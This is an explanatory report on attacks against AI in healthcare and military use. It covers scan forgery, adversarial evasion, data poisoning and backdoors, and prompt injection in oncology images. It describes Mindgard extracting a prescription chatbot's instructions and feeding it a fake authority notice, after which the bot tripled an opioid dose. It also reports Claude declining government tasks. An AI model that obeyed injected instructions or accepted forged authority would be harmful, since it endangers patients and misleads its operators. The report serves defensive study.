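| Note-writing | Listens to an appointment and drafts the notes | The patient and the doctor |
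| Patient chat | Answers questions about symptoms and medicines | The patient |
| Prescription renewal | Decides whether a patient should get more of a drug she already takes | The patient and her prescription records |

Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reports that AI is already widely used to transcribe appointments, flag abnormalities in images and schedule hospital work. Note-writing software is among the fastest-spreading tools. Many doctors say it reduces their paperwork, but insurers and regulators worry that it inflates bills by recording more diagnoses.

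The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the medical devices it has authorised that use AI. The list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs, compared with 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025. Most are in radiology, according to MedTech Dive. The list does not show how many hospitals, if any, use each device. It is also incomplete, because the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

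The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* states that, as of September 2026, no authorised device used generative AI or an LLM. The claim is hard to confirm from FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, in which the agency still asks manufacturers for the information that would let it identify such devices. If the claim is right, the language models used in American healthcare are in use without device authorisation. American law exempts administrative software from that requirement, along with some software that gives doctors advice whose basis they can check themselves. Doctors can also paste a case into a general chatbot not sold as a medical device.

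### From the scanner to the diagnosis

A hospital scan passes through several computers before anyone acts on it:

| Stage | What happens | How someone could alter the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | A technician takes the scan, and the attached computer sends it on | Malware on that computer, or a device on the cable |
| Archive, usually called PACS | A server stores the scan and hands out copies | A stolen password or a software flaw, which may open every scan |
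| AI model | Software reads a copy and reports what it finds | A change on the way to an outside supplier |
| Radiologist's computer | The radiologist views the scan and writes a report | Malware in the viewing program, which reaches only the scans opened there |
| Treating doctor | The doctor reads the report and decides on treatment | No change needed, since the report is already wrong |

Some images also arrive from other clinics, on a disc or through a shared server.

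In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested the connection between a CT scanner and the image archive in a working hospital, with the hospital's permission. One night they waited for the cleaning staff to open the doors, then hid a cheap miniature computer on that connection. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it by Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy and found that the hospital's network carried the images unencrypted. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff.

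The company that supplied the archive software had over 2,000 installations. It told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

### Adding and removing tumours

Mirsky and colleagues forged scans by cutting out a small cube, blanking its centre and having a neural network fill the gap. They trained one network on lung tumours to add tumours, and another on lungs with only tiny, harmless nodules to remove tumours. The program then added noise to hide the blurring and pasted the cube back into the scan. It needed no human help, so malware could run it inside a hospital network with no internet connection.

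Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 scans. For the first 80, they did not know that any scans had been altered. The researchers had added tumours to 30 of these scans and removed tumours from another 30, and the other 20 were genuine. The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, half of them altered.

| Altered scans | Attack succeeded, radiologists unaware | Attack succeeded, radiologists warned |
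|---|---|---|
| Tumour added | 99% | 60% |
| Tumour removed | 94% | 87% |

These percentages come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives higher ones, including 70% and 90% after the warning, which match the result of counting an AI screening model as a fourth reader that the attack fooled every time. The warning could not change how the model performed, so the lower figures better measure the warning's effect on the radiologists.

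The screening model had won a $1 million competition. Mirsky and colleagues write that the attack fooled it completely, and *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) repeats the figure of 100%. The detailed results show that the attack was slightly less successful. It made the model find cancer in all 30 patients with added tumours, but the model still found cancer in four of the 30 whose tumours the program had removed.

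The warning helped much more with added tumours than with removed ones, probably because a radiologist can examine a suspicious lump but has nothing to examine where a tumour used to be. The sample was small, with three radiologists each reading five scans, so 60% is nine of 15 readings. Warned radiologists also mistook genuine scans for fakes. In a separate test with crudely pasted tumours, one of the three spotted all ten fakes but also misjudged three of ten genuine scans.

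The radiologists, who saw only scans, judged that a third of the tumours added to the scans needed an immediate biopsy or surgery. In a hospital, a biopsy would eventually show that an added tumour wasn't there, but only after the patient had gone through the procedure. A removed tumour is more dangerous because nobody orders further tests for a patient whose scan looks healthy.

Image generators have improved a great deal in the seven years since the experiment, so a defence that looks for flaws in the forgery may become less effective. Mirsky and colleagues tried a method that detects edits in photographs from the camera's noise pattern, but it did not work on CT scans without adaptation, because a scanner computes its image from many measurements. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* compares programs trained to spot tampered scans. These programs also have to keep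 up with improving generators.

A digital signature added by the scanner would expose any later change to an image, however convincing the forgery, provided the radiologist's software checked the signature. The standard file format for medical images already has room for one, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use it. A signature would not help if malware on the scanner's own computer altered the image before signing.

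### A doctor with a reason to fool the model

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, described attackers who do not have to break into a system because they take the images themselves. American insurers pay according to diagnosis codes, and some doctors and hospitals already "upcode", choosing codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies. One estimate put medical fraud in the United States as high as $272 billion in 2011. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start asking for an algorithm's confirmation before paying for certain diagnoses.

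Suppose an insurer pays $1,500 for an eye treatment only when its model detects disease in a photograph of the patient's retina. A dishonest clinic could photograph healthy eyes and alter each image slightly so that the model detects disease, which is called an evasion attack. With 200 such patients a year, the clinic would collect $300,000. If it sent in a sick patient's photograph instead, the insurer could catch the swap by comparing it with earlier photographs, because retinas are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. That comparison is less likely to expose an altered photograph, which still shows the right patient's eye.

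The team built three image models, for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, and reported highly successful attacks on each, whether or not the attacker had access to the model. Medical models were easy targets because most were built from the same few published networks, so an attack developed on one had a good chance of working on another.

The fraud that Finlayson and colleagues described was hypothetical. A clinic that wants to cheat can enter a false code, and it has no reason to alter an image unless the insurer relies on a model to check it. The same incentive can operate without any attack. If note-writing software lists every condition a patient mentions, the bill may rise even though nobody decided to cheat.

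### False medicine in the training text

An attacker could also try to make a language model give bad medical advice by publishing false medical claims where its developer collects text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises a 2025 study in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to elicit them, but the model performed as well as before on standard tests.

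That share is about six times the share that made Souly and colleagues' largest model write gibberish, although the two faults are too different to compare directly. A hospital can't rely on ordinary test scores to detect such poisoning, because an exam with hundreds of questions may include none about the drug the attacker chose.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established links between diseases, drugs and other medical terms. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about one in five of its warnings was false. Such a filter works regardless of how an error got into the model, so it could also catch errors that nobody planted. It can't check claims about treatments too new to be in the database.

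### Instructions hidden in medical images

An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the training data, and can put the injected text in an image if the model reads images. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, photographs of skin, pictures from inside the gut and tissue under a microscope. They asked each model to describe an image and added an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy. The instruction was in the written prompt, the image itself or the image before it, sometimes in tiny or very faint letters.

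They carried out 594 attacks on four general-purpose models from 2024:

| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

This attack needed only one sentence, instead of the specially trained network used to forge a tumour in 2019. Faint letters worked about as well as bold ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core but much less well on the two Claude models. An attacker still has to get access to the image or the prompt, perhaps through a disc from an outside clinic or a malicious browser extension on a doctor's computer.

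Clusmann and colleagues then tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first one's answer. Neither defense worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the success rate of attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%, which would still be far too high for a hospital to accept.

The study included few patients, and its percentages are out of date because newer models have replaced all four. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) has since examined the same question in surgery. The more lasting lesson may be in the middle column of the table. Even without an attack, these models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of the cancers that specialists considered highly suspicious.

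### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah, a patient can ask an AI system to renew a prescription. The company Doctronic began the service around the turn of 2026, after the state agreed not to enforce some of its professional conduct rules against the company. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the patient confirms that she is in Utah, and the system reads her prescription history and asks about her health. It then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. A renewal cost $4 at launch. The service covers about 190 drugs, but not painkillers, ADHD medicines or anything injected.

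Doctors have checked every prescription renewal the AI has made, although early reports said that it renewed prescriptions without a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, clinicians review renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third they check a random sample. The department wrote this response in April to refuse a request from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board to suspend the pilot. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

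In January, the British security firm Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) describes how Mindgard's researchers got the chatbot to reveal its standing instructions, which showed that its knowledge ended in June 2024. They then gave it a fake announcement, dated after June 2024, from an invented medical authority. The chatbot had no way to check the announcement and accepted it. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the chatbot tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and stated that Covid-19 vaccines had been suspended.

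Mindgard says it reported the flaws to Doctronic on 23 January and got an automatic message two days later saying the problem was solved. It wrote again to say the flaws were still there, and Doctronic's support system closed that request too.

The test did not involve the Utah service or affect anyone's prescription. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said that the Utah system is built differently. It takes the drug from the patient's records, can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed, and checks the dose against outside databases. By his account, a user might persuade the chatbot to promise OxyContin, but the software behind it would not send the order. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Both companies have an interest in the dispute, since Mindgard sells AI security and Doctronic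 is describing its own safeguards.

If Pavelle's description is accurate, Doctronic limits what the model can order, as the company with the invoice agent should. That limit addresses the most alarming result of the test, but not false information about a patient who really does take the drug. Axios notes that a manipulated session could affect the medical summary, and in the pilot's first phase doctors judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. A doctor who reads that a patient has no side effects will probably approve the renewal, regardless of who put that statement there. However, patients can also lie to doctors in person, and few would manipulate a session to get a cholesterol pill.

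The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months neither the company nor the public had told the office of a serious safety incident. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to "typical users" much less likely. That conclusion does not cover attackers, although an attacker here would mostly endanger himself.

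In the state's results for the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and at least one of two doctors approved 97%. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests, and neither doctor would approve about 22 of those 720 on the information available. In the third phase, doctors would check only 5 to 10% of renewals, according to The Next Web (2026). If they checked 10%, they would see about two of the 22.

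Those cases weren't necessarily dangerous, since a doctor might only have wanted a new blood test. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though an independent evaluation has begun, according to State of Utah slides. All the figures describe ordinary patients, so they don't measure how well the checks would work against someone trying to deceive the system.

Utah's experiment is growing anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it won't intervene.

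### What the FDA requires and what it leaves to hospitals

Since March 2023, US law has required makers of new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to show the FDA how they will keep the devices secure. They must have a plan for finding, disclosing and fixing flaws after the devices go on sale, and must issue regular updates as well as urgent ones for critical flaws. They must also supply an inventory of components, known as a software bill of materials.

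The law applies when a maker seeks authorisation, so it doesn't cover a scanner the FDA cleared in 2015 unless the maker changes it enough to need a new application.

The hospital still has to install the updates, encrypt the traffic between its scanners and its archive, and decide who may log in. It may be slow. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing an old set of diagnosis codes cost major health centres up to $20 million each and took up to 15 years. Updating one scanner is far simpler, but someone must take it out of use and test it afterwards.

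For AI tools that aren't medical devices, hospitals can rely only on general privacy law and their contracts. Utah filled part of this gap with the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), which requires Doctronic to keep its security measures up to date and states that it waives no cybersecurity law.

### Are ransomware and ordinary errors the larger danger?

Nobody has shown that an attack on a medical AI system injured a patient. The researchers worked with a dummy, anonymised scans and a public chatbot, and even the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agents entered held statistics, according to OpenAI. Ransomware, by contrast, has already stopped hospitals from working. Mirsky and colleagues began their paper with the many attacks in 2018 that exposed records and interrupted care. A criminal needs no knowledge of radiology to lock a hospital's records, and can demand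 payment the same day.

GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without an attack and 89% with one, an increase of 67 percentage points. At that rate, an attacker would have to tamper with roughly a third of all the images to double the number of missed cancers. A more accurate model and a radiologist who looks at the scan herself would help a hospital's average patient much more than protection against hidden text.

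An attacker who targets one person, such as a political candidate, needs to alter only one scan, so the average is a poor guide to that person's risk. Mirsky and colleagues also imagine a form of ransomware in which a criminal alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. The radiologists in their study took about ten minutes to read each scan, so a hospital with 5,000 recent scans would need more than 800 hours to reread them all, and the readers would still miss most of the removed tumours. If the scanner had digitally signed every image, a computer could find the altered ones in minutes.

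## National security: AI in intelligence, targeting and defence networks

Armies have a motive to fool AI that few people have in healthcare, because an army gains whenever its enemy mistakes a missile launcher for a lorry. Soldiers used camouflage and decoys long before anyone trained computers to see through them, and now they can also try to fool the computers. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy.

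### Four military uses

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, identify objects and targets, plan operations, and do office work. In the United States, a single platform, Maven, covers most of the intelligence, targeting and planning uses. It began in April 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply machine learning to drone video. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes how the software company Palantir then built a system that draws on more than 150 sources, including satellites, radar and intercepted signals.

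Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to officials quoted in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days, so people can't read most of them. Its vision models, trained on millions of labelled images, draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component recommends which weapons to use on each target. Commanders also use Maven for logistics, simulations and budgets, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

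Pentagon officials said in September 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). They also said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February. "Helped" could mean that Maven found a previously unknown target or displayed one already on a list, and the officials did not give separate numbers for the two.

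Pentagon staff use GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, for office work. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had added versions of ChatGPT and Grok by September 2026. Three million military and civilian staff have access to it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Staff have used it to write reports to Congress, as Hale (2026) describes in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

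GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). It is doubtful that this was a daily figure, because Graham (2026) reports only a third more users for a whole week in September, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

Other countries disclose less. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools for analysts. Armed groups and governments can also use commercial models without a contract. Anthropic said that an Iran-linked user had used Claude to track American naval forces and compile targeting material (Schuler,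 2026, *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*).

### An enemy with time to prepare

Peacetime records are a poor guide to the risk of attacks on an army's vision models. An enemy that has found a weakness has strong reason to save it for a war, so the army may see no attacks before then. A bank, by contrast, sees fraud every day and can learn from it.

An enemy state that shoots down a drone and recovers a working model can also test the model in private for as long as it likes, without query limits or alarms. Grosse and colleagues found that this kind of white-box access was rare among the commercial systems they surveyed.

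Once defenders find a weakness, repairing it may take a long time. Security approval for a new Pentagon system can take up to 18 months, ExecutiveGov reports, though the department is reviewing the process. The Pentagon also can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, so retraining has to wait for scarce secure computers. Keeping a system on a classified network makes it harder for intruders to reach, but Maven has lost some of that protection. Until October 2026, Marines could use it only on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information. They can now use it on any network they are authorised to use, which gives intruders more places to start an attack.

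At worst, a targeting error kills people who were not lawful targets. Soldiers using Maven give final approval for the use of weapons, according to a Reuters story relayed by Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. How much protection this provides depends on how long they have to check each recommendation. An American admiral said that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one army corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell with about 20 people. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

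The actual pace was probably much slower. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 14 an hour. At that rate, the same 20 people would have had 84 minutes of combined working time per target. This calculation excludes the recommendations they rejected, and nobody has published how many there were. The Israeli officers told +972 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name.

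### Following an image to the operator

Suppose a drone films 200 vehicles on a road, one of which is a missile launcher, and a vision model searches the footage for it. The launcher's crew can hide it under a net, park inflatable copies nearby, or paint it with a pattern designed to confuse the model. These methods change what the camera films, so the crew doesn't need access to the computer running the model.

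They could also interfere with the drone's sensors. A laser may blind the camera, and a false navigation signal may make the drone record the launcher five kilometres from its real position. A missile would then hit the wrong place even though the image is genuine and the model identifies the launcher correctly. An intruder on the network that carries the footage could also delete the launcher from it, much as Mirsky and colleagues deleted tumours from scans.

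The vision model then labels each vehicle. A backdoor planted in training may make it label launchers as lorries if they have a certain roof marking. The platform next compares the label with other intelligence, which the enemy can corrupt with a false report. For example, an informer might say that an ordinary lorry at a warehouse carries missiles. If two allied agencies repeat his story, software that treats their reports as independent will count one source as three.

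A false yellow box on the operator's screen at least gives her a vehicle to examine, and she may notice that it is a bus. If the launcher has no box, she has no special reason to look at it among 199 other vehicles. Radiologists had the same trouble, even after a warning, with scans from which a tumour had been removed. A false blue box would be even worse for her side, because it would mark the launcher as something not to hit.

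### Patterns that fool a detector

An ordinary evasion attack changes the numbers in one digital image. A painted pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so the attacker changes the optimisation problem:

maximise the average of L(f(t(x + δ)), y) over many values of t

Here t is a simulated change in viewing conditions, such as a tilt, a shadow or a greater distance, and δ is limited to colours that a printer can reproduce. The other symbols mean the same as before. The attacker gets a pattern that works fairly well in many views instead of perfectly in one.

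Three experiments on civilian models indicate how well such patterns work outside the computer or laboratory. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a model would read it as a different sign. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), they then tried to hide a stop sign from detectors, which have to find an object before naming it. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu and colleagues printed a pattern on a T-shirt to hide the person wearing it. Intel later used a shirt of this kind to illustrate its own research for the Pentagon.

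| Attack | Success in easier conditions | Success in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign, against a model that only names signs | 100% of laboratory images | 84.8% of video frames from a moving car |
| Stop-sign poster designed for one detector, tried on another | 85.9% of frames indoors | 40.2% of frames outdoors |
| T-shirt worn by a moving person | 74% in digital tests | 57% of frames filmed in the real world |

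All three attacks became weaker, and the second was less than half as successful outdoors. The second is also the closest to a military case, because an army attacking an enemy's detector would often have to develop its pattern on a different detector.

A per-frame success rate exaggerates what the attacker gains, because software that follows an object from frame to frame can tolerate many misses. If the T-shirt fooled a detector in 57% of frames and each frame were independent, the detector would miss the wearer in ten consecutive frames only about 0.4% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because neighbouring frames look alike.

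Using several sensors makes the attack even harder, because ordinary printed colours may have little effect on a thermal camera and don't change the shape a laser scanner measures. The benefit depends on how the software combines the sensors' results. If it reports a vehicle when any one sensor detects it, the crew must fool every sensor to hide the launcher, but a decoy has to fool only one. If it requires detections from two sensors, decoys become harder to make and the launcher becomes easier to hide.

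Distance and weather also affect how well a patch works. If each pixel of an aerial image covers 30 centimetres, a one-metre patch fills about 11 pixels, too few to show a detailed pattern. Mud and rain can spoil the pattern, but they can also make an unpatched vehicle harder to recognise. An army may well do better with a simpler method, such as covering the vehicle with a net and branches, just as phishers crop images instead of computing gradients.

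### What GARD and SABER test

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has run two programmes on these attacks. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began in about 2019. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, existing defences usually stopped only particular attacks, and GARD sought defences that would defeat broad categories of attack.

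GARD's main public results are tools. DARPA (2021) released a library of machine-learning security tools and Armory, software that tests defences against known attacks in set scenarios, which researchers can change. Other researchers can therefore repeat a test, which wasn't possible for many early claims about defences. DARPA handed some of GARD's defences to the Pentagon's AI office in March 2024, as DefenseScoop reported in *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), but the handover doesn't show how well they work on equipment in service.

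The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team to attack military systems in realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that this is needed because, in most demonstrations, the researchers controlled all the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

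The red team's targets are a self-driving ground vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out the conditions:

- Each exercise lasts at least seven days, and the attackers have to consider several sensors.
- Their access ranges from white-box to "hidden-box", so the tests can show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.
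- They may use printed patches, hacking, electronic warfare and poisoned data, provided that the attack affects the AI.
- DARPA measures the computing power they use, as well as whether they degrade the system and the decisions of the person supervising it.

These conditions address many of the usual criticisms of laboratory work. But SABER excludes language models, so it won't test the kind of system behind GenAI.mil, and it isn't developing defences. Proposals for the 24-month programme were due in May 2025, so it should run into 2027. DARPA's public documents describe the tests but not their results. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and the agency must approve anything they publish.

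### Stolen models

A model's parameters are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model, remove its restrictions and search it for weaknesses without the developer knowing. The developer can't revoke the copy the way it could change a stolen password. Someone who steals an army's vision model may also learn something about the classified images used to train it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the hardware. It defines five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep few copies of the weights and limit which people and software can access them. They judged that the highest level would require help from governments.

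A large file is harder to remove quietly than a password. If a model takes up one terabyte and the computers holding it can send out only one gigabyte a day, stealing it over the network takes about 1,000 days. A thief who can walk out with a disk avoids that limit, which is one reason RAND's list includes insiders.

Some public cases are much easier for outsiders to confirm than others. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model file. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets, but he had taken documents about chips and computing systems, not a model. Neither case involved state hackers stealing a leading model's files.

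In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of large-scale model extraction, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on exports to China, and outsiders can't check its account records. If the figures are right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy customer might also reach, so a limit on queries per account would have done little to stop the extraction.

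### The NSA's centre and the defence act

The NSA opened its Artificial Intelligence Security Center in 2023 to work with industry and allied governments on protecting AI systems. In April 2024, the centre published guidance on deploying models securely. It can use what the agency knows about foreign hackers, including information a private company would never learn, but it mainly gives advice. The NSA also spies on other countries' systems, so it may sometimes gain from keeping a weakness secret, though nobody has shown that this has happened with an AI system.

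In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide AI security policy covering threats such as prompt injection, model tampering and model extraction. The Pentagon must also develop security standards for the AI it buys, covering insider threats, data poisoning and theft, and put them into contracts. Those standards could reach suppliers that advice alone would not persuade. A Senate bill would also make large AI suppliers report incidents to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

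### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also openly limit what an army does with a model, by writing restrictions into the contract and training the model to follow them. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. Talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries.

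The Pentagon argued that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought. Its security argument was that Claude might refuse an order mid-operation. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted this 2–1 on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Claude had already declined tasks that government users requested, and that the majority thought a defence system built on it might "fail to engage".

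Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, agreed on 27 August in a separate case under a different law. The government had claimed that the company might keep backdoor access to models in national security systems, but Lin found that it had none, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology days before he called it a risk.

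The two courts disagreed mostly about what counts as a risk. The appeals court read a law against "manipulating" a system as covering anything a supplier does to control how its product works, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not safety restrictions that an American company discloses. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

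In late March, a month after Trump's order, the Pentagon was still using Claude in the bombing campaign in Iran because the model was "deeply embedded" in military systems, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Judge Lin had remarked that a Pentagon with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude". That was a fair point about the Pentagon's motives, but stopping was evidently difficult, and a ruling can't solve that practical problem, whoever wins.

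An army is entitled to know before a battle what a model will refuse to do, and it can find out by testing the model on the tasks it plans to assign. GenAI.mil now has three suppliers, so it depends less on any one of them for office work, but switching models in a targeting system would still require retesting. A supplier's restriction may prevent harm if officers ask for something unlawful or the model isn't reliable enough to choose targets alone. The dispute was about whether the supplier or the government should judge if a use is lawful and the model reliable enough for it, which a security test can't settle.

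### What secrecy hides

Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the United States had used Maven and Claude to prioritise targets and provide strike coordinates on 28 February, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). He cited published reports and represents a party to the war. The Post's reporting supports the claim that American forces used Claude in the campaign, but it doesn't show what the model contributed to any particular strike, and people can't find out without access to the classified records.

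The Pentagon's public figures also omit how often Maven mislabels a vehicle, how many recommendations soldiers reject, and how many strikes hit the wrong target because of a software error. Even complete records might not reveal a successful deception, because an army that bombs a decoy may record it as a destroyed launcher, and the enemy has no reason to correct the mistake.

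## How often deployed AI systems are attacked

Civilian records of attacks on AI are more open than military ones, but they cover different things. In one survey, practitioners report whether they have ever seen an attack. Another samples companies that have already had a breach, and public databases collect news stories. None of these sources measures the share of deployed AI systems attacked in a given year.

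### Four kinds of evidence

The cases from finance, healthcare and other fields range from experiments to actual fraud:

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory attack | False temperatures in a demand forecast; 250 poisoned documents in a model's training text | The attack works under conditions the researchers chose |
| Test on a live system | The device hidden on a hospital's scanner network; Mindgard's conversations with Doctronic's chatbot | A system in service had the weakness |
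| Flaw repaired before any known misuse | EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Customers used a vulnerable product for a time |
| Malicious attack | Phishing pages with blurred images; masks and deepfakes shown to ID.me's face checks | Someone had a reason to fool the model and tried |

Only malicious attacks show that operators already have opponents, while the other three kinds show what an opponent could do. Public catalogues can mix these kinds together. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, for example, includes academics' attacks on working products, so its total isn't a count of malicious attacks.

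### What practitioners had seen by 2022

Grosse and colleagues describe their 2022 survey of 139 practitioners as the first published estimate of attacks on machine learning that never reached the news. They recruited participants through personal contacts and online communities, including one for a software library for testing models against attacks. Healthcare and IT security were the most common industries in the sample.

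They asked whether participants had ever experienced a "circumvention" of an AI-based workflow, product or system. Twenty-four said yes, or 17.3%, and two of the researchers sorted their descriptions:

| What the 24 participants described | Number | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 | 3.6% |
| A data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Another kind of attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 | 2.9% |
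| Too little to tell | 9 | 6.5% |

Some of the five attacks on machine learning are doubtful. Two participants described driverless cars that misread images, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A third wrote only of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The clearest cases were job seekers who spammed a system to find out what worked, and workers who feared automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The share is 1.4% if only those two count, and 10.1% if all five count and every vague answer also refers to an attack.

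The survey probably missed some attacks too. In answer to a later question, one participant described users who tested which comments triggered the abuse and spam filters, then shared what they learned. That is a search for an evasion attack, but it isn't among the five.

These figures cover everything a participant could remember, so they aren't yearly rates. Several people declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject or had never come across it, so those who took part may have had more to report than most. The questions predate the wide use of language models and didn't ask about prompt injection.

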